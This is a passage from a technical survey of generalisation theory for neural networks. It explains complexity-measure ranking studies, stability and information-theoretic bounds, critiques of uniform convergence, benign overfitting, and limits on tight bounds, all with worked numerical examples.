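| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness, scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus noise of 0.02 | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The *path norm* multiplies the squared weights along each route through the network and adds the results. *Sharpness* measures the smallest shift of the weights, in the worst direction, that pushes the training error above 10%. The best sharpness measure scored the same on $\Psi$ as a noisy reading of the true gap.

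The spectral bound ranked networks in the wrong order for changes in each of the seven settings. Deeper networks had smaller gaps but larger spectral complexity, and more dropout reduced the gap while the norms grew. These failures are compatible with the bound's success on random labels. Jiang and colleagues warn that randomising labels changes the data set artificially, so a measure that detects this change may still fail for ordinary changes in training.

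Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because a theory that fails badly in some settings can still have a good average. They compared 24 measures on CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, in more than 1.6 million rankings. Each *environment* was a pair of training set-ups that differed in one respect, such as a depth of two or three, with ten training runs of each. They discarded comparisons where the difference in error was within the noise, which left only 328 of 4,000 environments for width. They scored each measure by its error rate in its worst environment.

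Every measure had at least one environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction. This is a severe test, because a single odd pair of set-ups is enough to fail it. But when depth changed, many measures failed in most environments. Most measures did predict the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. As in the earlier study, path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures scored better on average than spectral ones. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures are fragile.

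### Why a good ranking is not a bound

Suppose three networks have population errors of 5%, 8% and 12%. A measure with values of 500%, 800% and 1,200% ranks them perfectly but gives no useful limit. Dividing those values by 1,000 keeps the ranking but puts each value below the network's true error. A limit of 15% for all three is valid and informative but cannot rank them. The ranking tests in both studies checked only the order of the values, and many of the measures were bounds with constants or smaller terms removed. Dziugaite and colleagues also tried to predict the gap from a linear function of each measure, but such a prediction can also fall below the true value.

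A good ranking also does not show that the measure controls the error, because a training setting may affect both, as Jiang and colleagues point out. Dziugaite and colleagues give the support vector machine as an example. A valid bound on its error uses the norm of the learned weights, but halving all the weights after training halves that norm without changing any prediction. The norm is informative only because of how the training rule produced it.

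### Pointwise bounds

*Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2026) states that most norm-based results still contain the product of layer norms. It also mentions non-vacuous Frobenius-norm bounds for two-layer networks. Bazinet and colleagues say that some norm-based bounds cannot be computed because they contain intractable constants.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the norms with a count of the directions a network uses. In the finite-family bound, every model had an equal share $1/|H|$ of the total weight, and the penalty was the logarithm of $1$ over that share. Li and Xu start from a distribution $\pi$ over models, fixed before seeing the data, and give each model $f$ the *pointwise dimension*

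$$\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))},$$

where $B(f,\varepsilon)$ contains all models within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $f$, measured by how much their losses differ. Networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight now count together. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the dimension but adds to the bound directly, and the theorem uses the best compromise for each model.

For fully connected networks with layer widths $w_0,\dots,w_d$, this leads, up to constants, logarithms and some simplification, to

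$$L(f)-\hat L_S(f)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^d (w_i+w_{i-1})\,d_{\mathrm{eff},i}}\,,$$

here with $L$ and $\hat L_S$ as averages of a bounded loss. The effective dimension $d_{\mathrm{eff},i}$ is a smoothed count of the directions that the training data occupy on entering layer $i$. If the signals in a layer of 1,024 units vary in only a few directions, most of its million weights barely matter. The formula contains no product of norms and sets no limit on the number of parameters.

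The formula has unspecified constants, so it does not certify an error rate for any network. Setting them to 1 gives a rough idea of the scale. With five layers of 1,024 by 1,024 weights, 60,000 examples and an effective dimension of 10 in each layer, the right-hand side is 1.3, which is vacuous. To bound the gap by 0.1, the five effective dimensions would have to add up to about 0.3. A smoothed count can be that small, and Li and Xu report effective ranks near zero in most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR10. But their theorem is for fully connected networks, and a ResNet is convolutional. They also report that the measure falls as networks get larger and that their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones, but a bound of many thousands of per cent can shrink that much and still be vacuous.

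Another obstacle to computing the bound is that the version Li and Xu prove without extra conditions depends partly on the unknown data distribution. A second theorem uses only the training sample, but it assumes that the directions visible in the sample match those in the population closely enough. Li and Xu leave open how to verify this assumption from regularity properties of the learned features, and suggest splitting the sample as another possible approach.

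## Bounds that use the training procedure

A bound can also use assumptions about the training procedure. If training without a particular example would have produced nearly the same network, the network's low loss on that example can't come from having memorised it.

### Uniform stability

A training procedure $A$ turns a sample $S$ into a network $A(S)$, usually with some random choices such as the order of the examples. Let $\ell(h,z)$ be the loss of a network $h$ on an example $z$. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call the procedure $\varepsilon$-*uniformly stable* if, for any two samples $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example,

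$$\sup_z\ \mathbb E_A\big[\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

The condition must hold for every sample and every $z$, and it averages only over the procedure's random choices. It implies that the expected generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$.

The proof replaces a training example $z_i$ with a fresh example $z_i'$ from the same distribution, which gives a new sample $S^{(i)}$. The loss of $A(S)$ on $z_i$ has the same average as the loss of $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$, because in both cases the network is evaluated on an example from its own training sample. Since $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ differ in one example, stability implies that the average losses of $A(S)$ and $A(S^{(i)})$ on $z_i'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The average loss of $A(S)$ on the fresh example $z_i'$ is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of its average loss on the training example $z_i$. Averaging over all $i$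 shows that the average training error and average population error differ by at most $\varepsilon$.

The expectation is over samples and training runs, so the theorem doesn't certify any single network. It also gives no useful bound for a procedure that can fit any labels. If two samples differ only in the label of one photograph and the procedure fits both perfectly, the two networks disagree on that photograph, so the zero-one loss changes by 1 and $\varepsilon=1$. The networks that fitted random labels on CIFAR10 came close to this case. Uniform stability doesn't depend on the actual data, and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* mentions data-dependent versions as a response.

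### Stochastic gradient descent

Hardt and colleagues proved that stochastic gradient descent is stable under conditions on the loss as a function of the weights. Let $L$ be the largest possible length of its gradient, and let $\beta$ limit how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. For a convex loss, whose graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points, $T$ steps of sizes $\alpha_t\le 2/\beta$ give

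$$\varepsilon\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t .$$

The proof compares two training runs, one on $S$ and one on $S'$, with the same initial weights and random choices. Most steps use an example that both samples contain, and for a convex loss such a step never moves the two sets of weights further apart. On average, one step in $n$ uses the example that differs, and that step adds at most $2\alpha_tL$ to the distance between the weights.

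With a constant step size $\alpha$ and $k$ passes through the data, the bound is $2L^2\alpha k$, which does not depend on $n$. For $L=1$, $\alpha=0.01$ and ten passes, it is 0.2. More data tightens the bound only if the step size or the number of passes also decreases. If the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere), the bound is $2L^2/(\gamma n)$ however long training lasts.

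The loss of a deep network is not convex, so even a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by up to $1+\alpha_t\beta$. With $\alpha_t=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, a thousand steps could multiply it by about 21,000. The non-convex theorem therefore requires steps that shrink at least as fast as $c/t$. The two runs are identical until the differing example first comes up, which usually takes a large part of the first pass, and by then the steps are tiny. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives, with $s=\beta c/(1+\beta c)$,

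$$\varepsilon\le\frac{T^{s}\,(2cL^2)^{1-s}}{s\,(n-1)} .$$

With $L=\beta=c=1$, 50,000 examples and ten passes, the bound is 4%, but raising $\beta$ to 10 increases it to 355%. The 4% also depends on a slow step-size schedule, in which the 500,000 step sizes add up to about 14. Constant steps of 0.01 would add up to 5,000. *Stability of SGD* (2021) points out that constant steps matter in practice and that the same proof technique then gives an exponentially growing bound.

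Hardt and colleagues used constant step sizes on CIFAR10. They trained pairs of networks with the same random seed on samples that differed in one example. The distance between each pair's weights grew more slowly than linearly, so they called their bounds pessimistic. Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, which suggests that stability reflects a real property of training.

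"Train faster, generalize better" also concludes that fast training is enough to prevent overfitting. The later random-label experiment undermines this explanation, because fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. The non-convex bound grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$ and uses the same $L$ and $\beta$ for both kinds of label. Suppose random labels need three times as many steps and lead to a gap of 90%. For a smooth loss that closely tracks the error rate, the bound for random labels must then be at least about 90%. It is also less than three times the bound for true labels, so the bound for true labels is at least about 30%.

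*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kuzborskij and Lampert, 2017) averages over the data distribution instead of taking the worst sample. Its non-convex bound can replace $\beta$ with a quantity that depends on the curvature of the loss at the initial weights. On MNIST, with a network of 18,000 parameters, this bound was about ten times tighter than the worst-case bound. But the theorem covers only a single pass and requires $c\le 1/\big(4(2\beta\ln T)^2\big)$. With $L=\beta=1$ and 50,000 steps, the weights can move at most 0.006 in total.

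Other optimisers need their own analysis. Hardt and colleagues note that gradient descent on the full sample is not uniformly stable for non-convex losses, because every step uses the example that differs between the two training sets. They left open whether momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, harms stability. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) claims that stochastic gradient descent remains stable with momentum.

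### Checking stability

These theorems apply to a real training run only if $L$ and $\beta$ are finite and known. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so in general no finite $\beta$ exists. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) also objects that most bounds of this kind rest on strong and unrealistic assumptions.

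An alternative is to retrain the network without one training example and see what changes. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2021) proves limits on what such tests can establish without assumptions about the data or the training procedure. *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends these limits to tests with a finite computing budget. Both papers use a less demanding, average-case notion of stability: with probability at least $1-\delta$, removing one training example changes the prediction on a new input by at most $\varepsilon$.

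Suppose a test may wrongly certify an unstable procedure at most 5% of the time, and $\delta=0.05$. Even if the procedure is perfectly stable, a test that uses ten full training runs will certify it with probability at most 8.4%. Near-certain success requires at least 59 runs. Limited data can constrain the test even more. For photographs, where the possible inputs vastly outnumber those a test could try, a test with no data beyond one training set succeeds at most 5.3% of the time, even with 59 runs.

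These limits apply to tests that treat the procedure as a black box, so they don't rule out a proof that a specific algorithm is stable. Another option is to make a procedure stable by bagging, which averages the predictions of models trained on random resamples of the data. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) shows that bagging guarantees some level of stability whatever the underlying procedure. The guarantee covers the averaged predictor, not the original network.

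### Information about the sample

Stability measures how much one training example matters. A related approach uses the *mutual information* $I(S;W)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the whole training sample $S$ from knowing the trained weights $W$. It is zero if $S$ and $W$ are independent. The usual unit here is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that

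$$\big|\mathbb E[L(W)-\hat L_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(S;W)}{n}} ,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how widely the loss on a random example can spread. If the weights were independent of the sample, the expected gap would be zero. The proof shows that a small amount of mutual information can move an average only slightly away from its value under independence.

A loss between 0 and 1 has $\sigma=1/2$. If the weights carry 1,000 nats of information about 50,000 examples, or only about 0.03 bits per example, the expected gap is at most $\sqrt{0.5\times1{,}000/50{,}000}=0.10$. The guarantee for a single run is much weaker. With the same 1,000 nats, Xu and Raginsky's version limits the gap to 0.89 at 95% confidence.

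For a finite family, $I(S;W)$ is at most $\ln|H|$, the quantity in the union bound. It can be much smaller when many different samples lead to the same weights. But with a fixed random seed, training is deterministic, and the information equals the entropy of the weights, which can be infinite if the data are continuous. For example, the exact average of $n$ real-valued measurements has infinitely many digits, all of which depend on the sample, even though averaging is not prone to overfitting.

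### Ghost examples

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, repair this by asking an easier question about the sample. Draw $2n$ examples in $n$ pairs, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. The other is a "ghost" that training never uses. The *conditional mutual information*, or CMI, is how much the trained weights reveal about the coin flips to someone who already knows all $2n$ examples. A model that reveals one training example completely, and nothing about the others, now gives away only one bit. The CMI is at most $n\ln2$ nats, and

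$$\big|\mathbb E[L(W)-\hat L_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathrm{CMI}}{n}} .$$

To limit the expected gap to 10% with 50,000 examples, the CMI must be at most 250 nats, which is the information in about 361 of the 50,000 coin flips. If the training error is zero, a sharper bound of $3\,\mathrm{CMI}/n$ raises this limit to about 2,400 flips.

CMI is finite but not necessarily small. If $2n$ real numbers are known, the exact average of $n of them almost always reveals which ones were averaged, so its CMI is the maximum. A network trained with a known seed probably also has the maximum CMI, because different training sets rarely produce exactly the same weights. At the maximum, the square-root bound is 118%. Steinke and Zakynthinou also define an *evaluated* CMI, which measures only the information in the losses on the $2n$ examples. Under the zero-one loss, a network that classifies all $2n$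 examples correctly reveals nothing, but the lookup-table predictor still reveals every flip.

The bound requires an upper limit on the CMI of the weights, which is difficult to establish in practice. A program that guesses the coin flips from the weights can show that the CMI is large. If it fails, a better program might still succeed, so the failure doesn't show that the CMI is small.

### The models visited in training

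Training passes through a sequence of weights, and the user may keep any of them. A bound that is worst-case over this *trajectory* covers every choice. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, give a template for such bounds. Let $\mathcal W_S$ be the set of weights visited on sample $S$. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, up to constants,

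$$\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}\big(L(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{C(\mathcal W_S)+I(S,\mathcal W_S)+\ln(1/\zeta)}{n}} .$$

$C$ measures the complexity of the trajectory, $I$ measures how strongly the trajectory depends on the data, and the last term sets the confidence.

The main difficulty is that the training trajectory depends on the data. If someone had fixed 500 sets of weights before drawing 50,000 examples, the ordinary union bound would limit the generalisation gap to 1 percentage point for all of them at 95% confidence. This argument requires weights chosen independently of the sample, so it fails for real trajectories.

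One family of complexity measures uses *fractal dimension*, which describes how fast the number of small balls needed to cover the training trajectory grows as the balls shrink. Halving the radius doubles the number for a smooth curve, which has dimension one, and quadruples it for a surface, which has dimension two. A path that turns back on itself at every scale can have a dimension in between. But a real run visits finitely many points, and a finite set has dimension zero, so any nonzero estimate for a run is an extrapolation.

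The *lifetime sum* avoids this problem. Each visited set of weights is treated as a point, and straight segments between pairs of points connect them all with the smallest possible total length. The lifetime sum is the sum of these segments' lengths, each raised to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Points in tight clusters add little to it. *Positive magnitude*, another measure of this kind, is roughly the number of points that look distinct at a chosen scale.

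The geometry affects the bound only mildly, because the bound depends on the lifetime sum only through its logarithm. With $\alpha=1$, 50,000 examples, and a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, increasing the lifetime sum from 10 to 1,000 raises the geometric terms from 4.7 to 5.6 percentage points. To add no more than 10 points, the information term can be at most 111 nats for the entire trajectory. Leroux and colleagues call this term essentially intractable for deep networks trained with stochastic gradient descent or Adam.

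Researchers had no computable bound, so they looked for correlations between the fractal dimension of the training trajectory and the generalisation gap. *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) proposed a way to estimate a fractal dimension from the trajectory, and improved performance by penalising that dimension during training. According to *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), such estimates correlated significantly with the gap on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024) extended the experiments and found cases where the results disagree with the theory.

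### Replacing the information term

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, remove the information term by assuming that the whole trajectory is stable. The assumption compares two training runs whose data differ in $J$ examples. For any weights that a rule picks from the first trajectory, such as those with the worst gap, the second trajectory must contain weights whose loss on every possible example is within $J\beta_n$ of the picked weights' loss, on average over the random choices in training. The stability parameter $\beta_n$ is unrelated to the smoothness constant $\beta$.

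The new trajectory is independent of the $J$ examples that dropped out, so they can serve as a small test set for it. This leads to

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal W_S}\big(L(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big)\Big]\le 2\,\mathbb E\big[\hat{\mathfrak R}_J(\mathcal W_S)\big]+2J\beta_n ,$$

where $\hat{\mathfrak R}_J$ is the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory's losses on $J$ independent examples. A larger $J$ lowers the first term and raises the second. If $\beta_n$ shrinks as $1/n$, the best compromise shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$, more slowly than the usual $n^{-1/2}$. Geometric measures such as the lifetime sum can then bound the Rademacher term.

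Tuci and colleagues estimated this bound for two networks, each trained to convergence and then fine-tuned for 500 steps on new data. They used two learning rates and two batch sizes.

| Network and data | Largest measured gap in a run | Estimated bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 6.4–12.8% | 68–105% |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST superpixels | 4.6–5.5% | 48–76% |

Six of the eight estimates are below 100%, but none of them uses the geometry of the trajectory. To avoid estimating how fast the loss changes with the weights, the team bounded the Rademacher term by $\sqrt{2\ln T/J}$, which depends only on the number of steps $T$. Setting $J=250$ reproduces the smallest estimate, 47.8%. The step count contributes 44.6 points of this and the stability term 3.2.

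The estimates are not certificates either, because they concern an expected gap and nobody has proved the stability assumption for these runs. The paper's proof for non-convex losses covers stochastic gradient descent with step sizes that shrink as $c/k$ at step $k$, but the experiments used Adam. The team instead estimated $\beta_n$ by replacing 50 examples and comparing losses on 500 held-out points, which they acknowledge is optimistic. For their largest estimate, 0.00055, to hold, replacing 50 training examples must change whether the matched networks classify an image correctly at most 2.8% of the time, for every possible image. That is hard to believe for images near the boundary between two classes.

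## Whether uniform convergence can explain why networks generalise

The norm-based bounds rely on uniform convergence over a set of models, and they may be loose simply because the set includes models that training never returns. Nagarajan and Kolter, who had found that two of these bounds grow with the amount of data on MNIST, proved that uniform convergence can fail even when the set contains only models that training does return.

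### The smallest possible set of models

Fix a training procedure $A$ and its random choices, so that each sample $S$ leads to one model $A(S)$. Choose a collection $\mathcal S$ of samples with total probability at least $1-\delta$, and keep only the models that $A$ returns on those samples. The *tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound* is

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}=\min_{\mathcal S:\,\Pr(\mathcal S)\ge 1-\delta}\ \ \sup_{S,\,T\in\mathcal S}\big|L(A(T))-\hat L_S(A(T))\big| .$$

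Any two-sided uniform convergence bound on a fixed set that contains these models is at least this large. The samples $S$ and $T$ vary separately, so each model must have a small gap on every sample in the collection, including those it was not trained on. The user may discard a share $\delta$ of the samples, but must discard the same ones for every model.

### A classifier that memorises harmless noise

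In the simplest version of Nagarajan and Kolter's example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each input has one signal coordinate, $2y/\sqrt n$, and $N$ noise coordinates. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $32/N$, so their squares add up to about 32. One gradient step from zero weights gives a linear classifier a signal weight of $2\sqrt n$ and noise weights $\sum_i y_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is the noise in training example $i$.

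For 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the table shows what the signal and an example's own memorised noise each add to the score. Each entry is multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means a correct answer.

| Input | Signal | Memorised noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | −28 |

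The noise from other training examples also changes each total by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier therefore labels every training example correctly and mislabels only about 0.004% of new examples. But when the noise in the training examples is reversed, it mislabels all of them.

Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as likely as the original. If $\delta\le 1/4$, each falls outside $\mathcal S$ with probability at most 1/4, so both are in $\mathcal S$ for at least half of all samples. Almost all of these samples produce a classifier that behaves as in the table. The definition of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ compares this classifier's population error, which is close to 0, with its error on the reversed sample, which is 1.

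By the general theorem, for any $\varepsilon>0$, with enough noise coordinates, the generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ while $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$, even though every model in the set can have a population error below $\varepsilon$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. As the training set size $n$ grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$. To build the bad set, they moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label, which again gives a sample as likely as the original. The network misclassified the entire set, even with 60,000 points.

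Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) conjecture that deep networks beyond their two examples also learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has tiny fluctuations around the training points. The fluctuations hardly affect new inputs, because new inputs rarely land in them. This is plausible, but the two examples don't establish it for photographs, because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs and reverse it.

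### Which bounds the theorem covers

Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result does not exclude uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The result also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between population and training error in both directions. A guarantee only needs to limit how far the population error exceeds the training error. In the linear example, the difference is in the other direction, with a population error near 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed sample.

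*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that the argument does not work against one-sided bounds. Let $\mathcal S$ contain only the samples on which training gives a small population error. If training usually succeeds, $\mathcal S$ has high probability, and every model trained on a sample in $\mathcal S$ has small population error by definition. The one-sided version of $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{alg}}$ is then small too.

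However, choosing $\mathcal S$ this way assumes that training succeeds, which is what the bound was supposed to explain. Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing proof techniques bound both directions and are hard to make one-sided. They also extend their result to PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually present as one-sided. The theorem is a serious objection to the methods in use, but it doesn't rule out every uniform convergence argument.

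### Bounding a nearby model

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with a single weight, for which uniform convergence gives a good bound. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, turn this idea into a general method. They replace the trained model $h$ with a *surrogate* $Q$ and split the population error. If $h$ has zero training error,

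$$L(h)=\big[L(h)-L(Q)\big]+\big[L(Q)-\hat L_S(Q)\big]+\hat L_S(Q).$$

Uniform convergence only has to control the middle term. The other two need separate arguments.

Their demonstration uses inputs of 100 random bits. An artificial learner labels every input correctly except the opposites of its training inputs, with all bits flipped, which it mislabels unless they are also training inputs. With 1,000 examples, its population error is below $10^{-27}$. But flipping every bit of the training set and switching the labels gives an equally likely sample, on which the classifier trained on the original sample almost certainly gets everything wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

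The surrogate discards the first $k$ bits of every training input and averages over random replacements. This leaves the expected population error unchanged but makes errors on the flipped sample rare. With $k=20$, the resulting theorem bounds the original learner's expected gap by about 1.4%.

This learner uses the true labelling rule to decide its answers, so the example shows only that the method can work. A poorly chosen surrogate can also make the explanation circular. If $Q$ is the average model over all possible samples, its expected training error equals the expected population error of $h$, and the formula adds nothing new. Even in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, the bound on the one-weight classifier is only part of the explanation. The rest comes from calculating directly that memorised noise shifts a new example's score by about 1, compared with a signal of 4.

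### Benign overfitting

Label noise makes the puzzle harder, because a model that fits the training set exactly has also fitted the errors in the labels. The standard test case is linear regression with labels $y=\langle w^*,x\rangle+\xi$, where $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. $L$ is now the average squared error, so no predictor can have a population loss below $\sigma^2$. If the inputs have more coordinates than there are examples, many weight vectors fit the sample exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm, called the *minimum-norm interpolator*.

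Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler, in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020), found conditions under which the minimum-norm linear model that fits noisy training data perfectly has a population loss that still approaches the noise variance, $\sigma^2$, as the amount of data grows. With enough data, fitting the noise therefore adds almost nothing to the population loss.

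Zhou and colleagues analyse a simple case with a few signal coordinates and a huge number of "junk" coordinates, whose variances add up to $\lambda$. With enough junk coordinates, the junk parts of any two examples are almost perpendicular, so the weights can fit each training example's label noise along that example's junk direction. A new input's junk part is almost perpendicular to all of these directions, so the fitted noise barely affects the prediction. The signal weights are what training with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ would give, and this decay has a negligible effect if $\lambda$ grows more slowly than the number of training examples, $n$.

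More generally, the data must have a few directions with large variance, far fewer than $n$, and many with small variance. The *effective rank* of the small-variance directions, $R=(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2/\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are their variances, must be much larger than $n$. It equals the number of these directions if their variances are all equal. Their total variance must also be small enough that losing the part of the signal in them does little harm.

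Overfitting is far from harmless when these conditions fail. For Gaussian inputs with $p$ coordinates, even the best possible interpolator, chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, has an expected loss of

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p-1}{p-1-n}.$$

With about twice as many coordinates as examples, this is twice the unavoidable loss. With eleven times as many, it is 10% above it.

### Uniform convergence over exact fits

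In the junk-coordinate example, Zhou and colleagues first confirm Nagarajan and Kolter's conclusion. Reversing the signs of the junk coordinates gives an equally likely sample. If there are no signal coordinates, the interpolator predicts $-y$ on this sample wherever the label is $y$, so its average squared error is $4\sigma^2$. The two-sided gap is therefore at least $3\sigma^2$, but explaining the interpolator's success would require a bound of $\sigma^2$. They then restrict uniform convergence to weight vectors that fit the observed sample exactly. This excludes the original interpolator when the reversed sample is observed, because it doesn't fit that sample. Valiant's original framework used the same kind of restriction.

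This version works, because the worst population loss among all exact fits with a norm at most $\alpha$ times the minimum approaches $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. If training ends with a norm 10% above the minimum, the population loss is therefore at most 21% above $\sigma^2$ in the limit. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact minimum in practice.

In this example, a low norm is not enough for uniform convergence without an exact fit to the training data. Zhou and colleagues proved that the two-sided gap over all weight vectors with a norm no larger than the interpolator's grows without limit. They conjectured that the one-sided gap does too, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) have since proved this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Norm bounds therefore fail here even when they are one-sided.

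Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the positive result to linear regression with general Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every exact fit with norm at most $B$ satisfies

$$L(w)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,V}{n},$$

where $V$ is the total variance of the weak directions and $\gamma$ tends to zero under the conditions for benign overfitting. The minimum norm is at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{n/V}$. Substituting this for $B$ gives

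$$L(\hat w)\lesssim\Big(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{V/n}\Big)^2,$$

which approaches $\sigma^2$ when $V/n$ becomes small enough. The interpolator's norm grows as it fits more noise, but at exactly the rate that the bound can tolerate.

The constant in front of $B^2V/n$ must be 1, because a bound with a factor of 2 would level off at $2\sigma^2$ rather than $\sigma^2$. An earlier theorem of this kind had a factor of $200{,}000\log^3 n$. Koehler and colleagues rely on Gaussian inputs to get a constant of 1, and $\gamma$ contains another constant, which they show only to be at most 66. If it is 66, the theorem needs at least 13,000 examples to apply at 95% confidence. They see no reason for a similar result to hold only for Gaussian data, but they leave the extension open.

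Bartlett and Long used benign overfitting to prove a different negative result, that no bound on the *excess* loss, $L-\sigma^2$, can be tight if it depends only on the learned model and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues explain that this does not contradict their own theorem, because the bounds that Bartlett and Long exclude cannot use the training error or the noise level, while a bound for exact fits uses the fact that the training error is zero.

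*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that these defences need either a surrogate or a restricted problem, and that turning them into tight bounds for modern networks on real data is still an open problem.

### No bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether any generalisation bound, based on uniform convergence or not, can be *uniformly tight*, meaning that it stays close to the population error for every algorithm and every distribution. Their first result is that no bound computed only from the training set, the learned model and the model family is uniformly tight when the family has VC dimension $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples.

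The proof builds on the no-free-lunch argument. Take $d$ equally likely inputs that the family shatters, and label them at random. With $d/2$ examples, a randomly chosen model that fits the sample has a population error of about 25% or more. But some algorithm might return the true labelling, which also belongs to the family and fits the sample. Nobody can tell from the model and the sample which case has occurred. So any estimate of the error must be off by at least 12.5 percentage points about half the time or more in at least one of the two cases.

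A bound may still depend on which algorithm produced the model, but Gastpar and colleagues show that this is not always enough. In one example, an input is a list of $d$ whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of those numbers modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on ten elevenths of the inputs, so a learned rule of this kind has an error of either 0% or about 91%.

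Suppose an algorithm favours some of these rules and returns a favoured one whenever one fits the sample. With fewer than $d$ examples, a rule outside the favoured set could have produced the same sample. Averaged over the rules, even an estimator with a full description of the algorithm comes within 45 points of the true error at most about 60% of the time. Guessing either 0% or 91% by coin flip would come that close 50% of the time. The better such an algorithm does on its favoured rules, the harder it is to tell from the sample whether it has succeeded.

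There are two ways around these theorems. One is to specify the data distributions for which the bound is meant to be tight, as Koehler and colleagues do by assuming Gaussian inputs. The other is to assume something about the algorithm that stops it from learning families of rules like the favoured ones above. In the extreme case, the algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same model, whose training error accurately estimates its population error.

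How much this matters for deep learning depends on whether a bound has to be tight everywhere. The first proof includes every possible labelling of the inputs, but a bound that explains why networks recognise cats need not also be tight for images with scrambled labels. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can compute a bound for a trained network and check whether it is tight, and that it is debatable which published bounds their theorems cover. A certificate can still be valid and small for one network even if the same formula is loose for others.

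### Which explanations survive

Uniform convergence can explain why a model generalises after fitting noise, as it does in Gaussian linear regression. This limits Nagarajan and Kolter's argument, but they are still right that two-sided bounds over a fixed set can be vacuous even when every model in the set generalises. A successful explanation has to use more information, such as the model's exact fit to this sample or its closeness to a simpler model. None of the positive results here covers a deep network trained on photographs.

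*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that we should not expect any single classical mechanism to explain all observed generalisation. It adds that stability, the main alternative to uniform convergence, is often uninformative for models that fit their data exactly. According to the paper, the field still lacks a sharp theorem separating the cases that stability explains from those it cannot.

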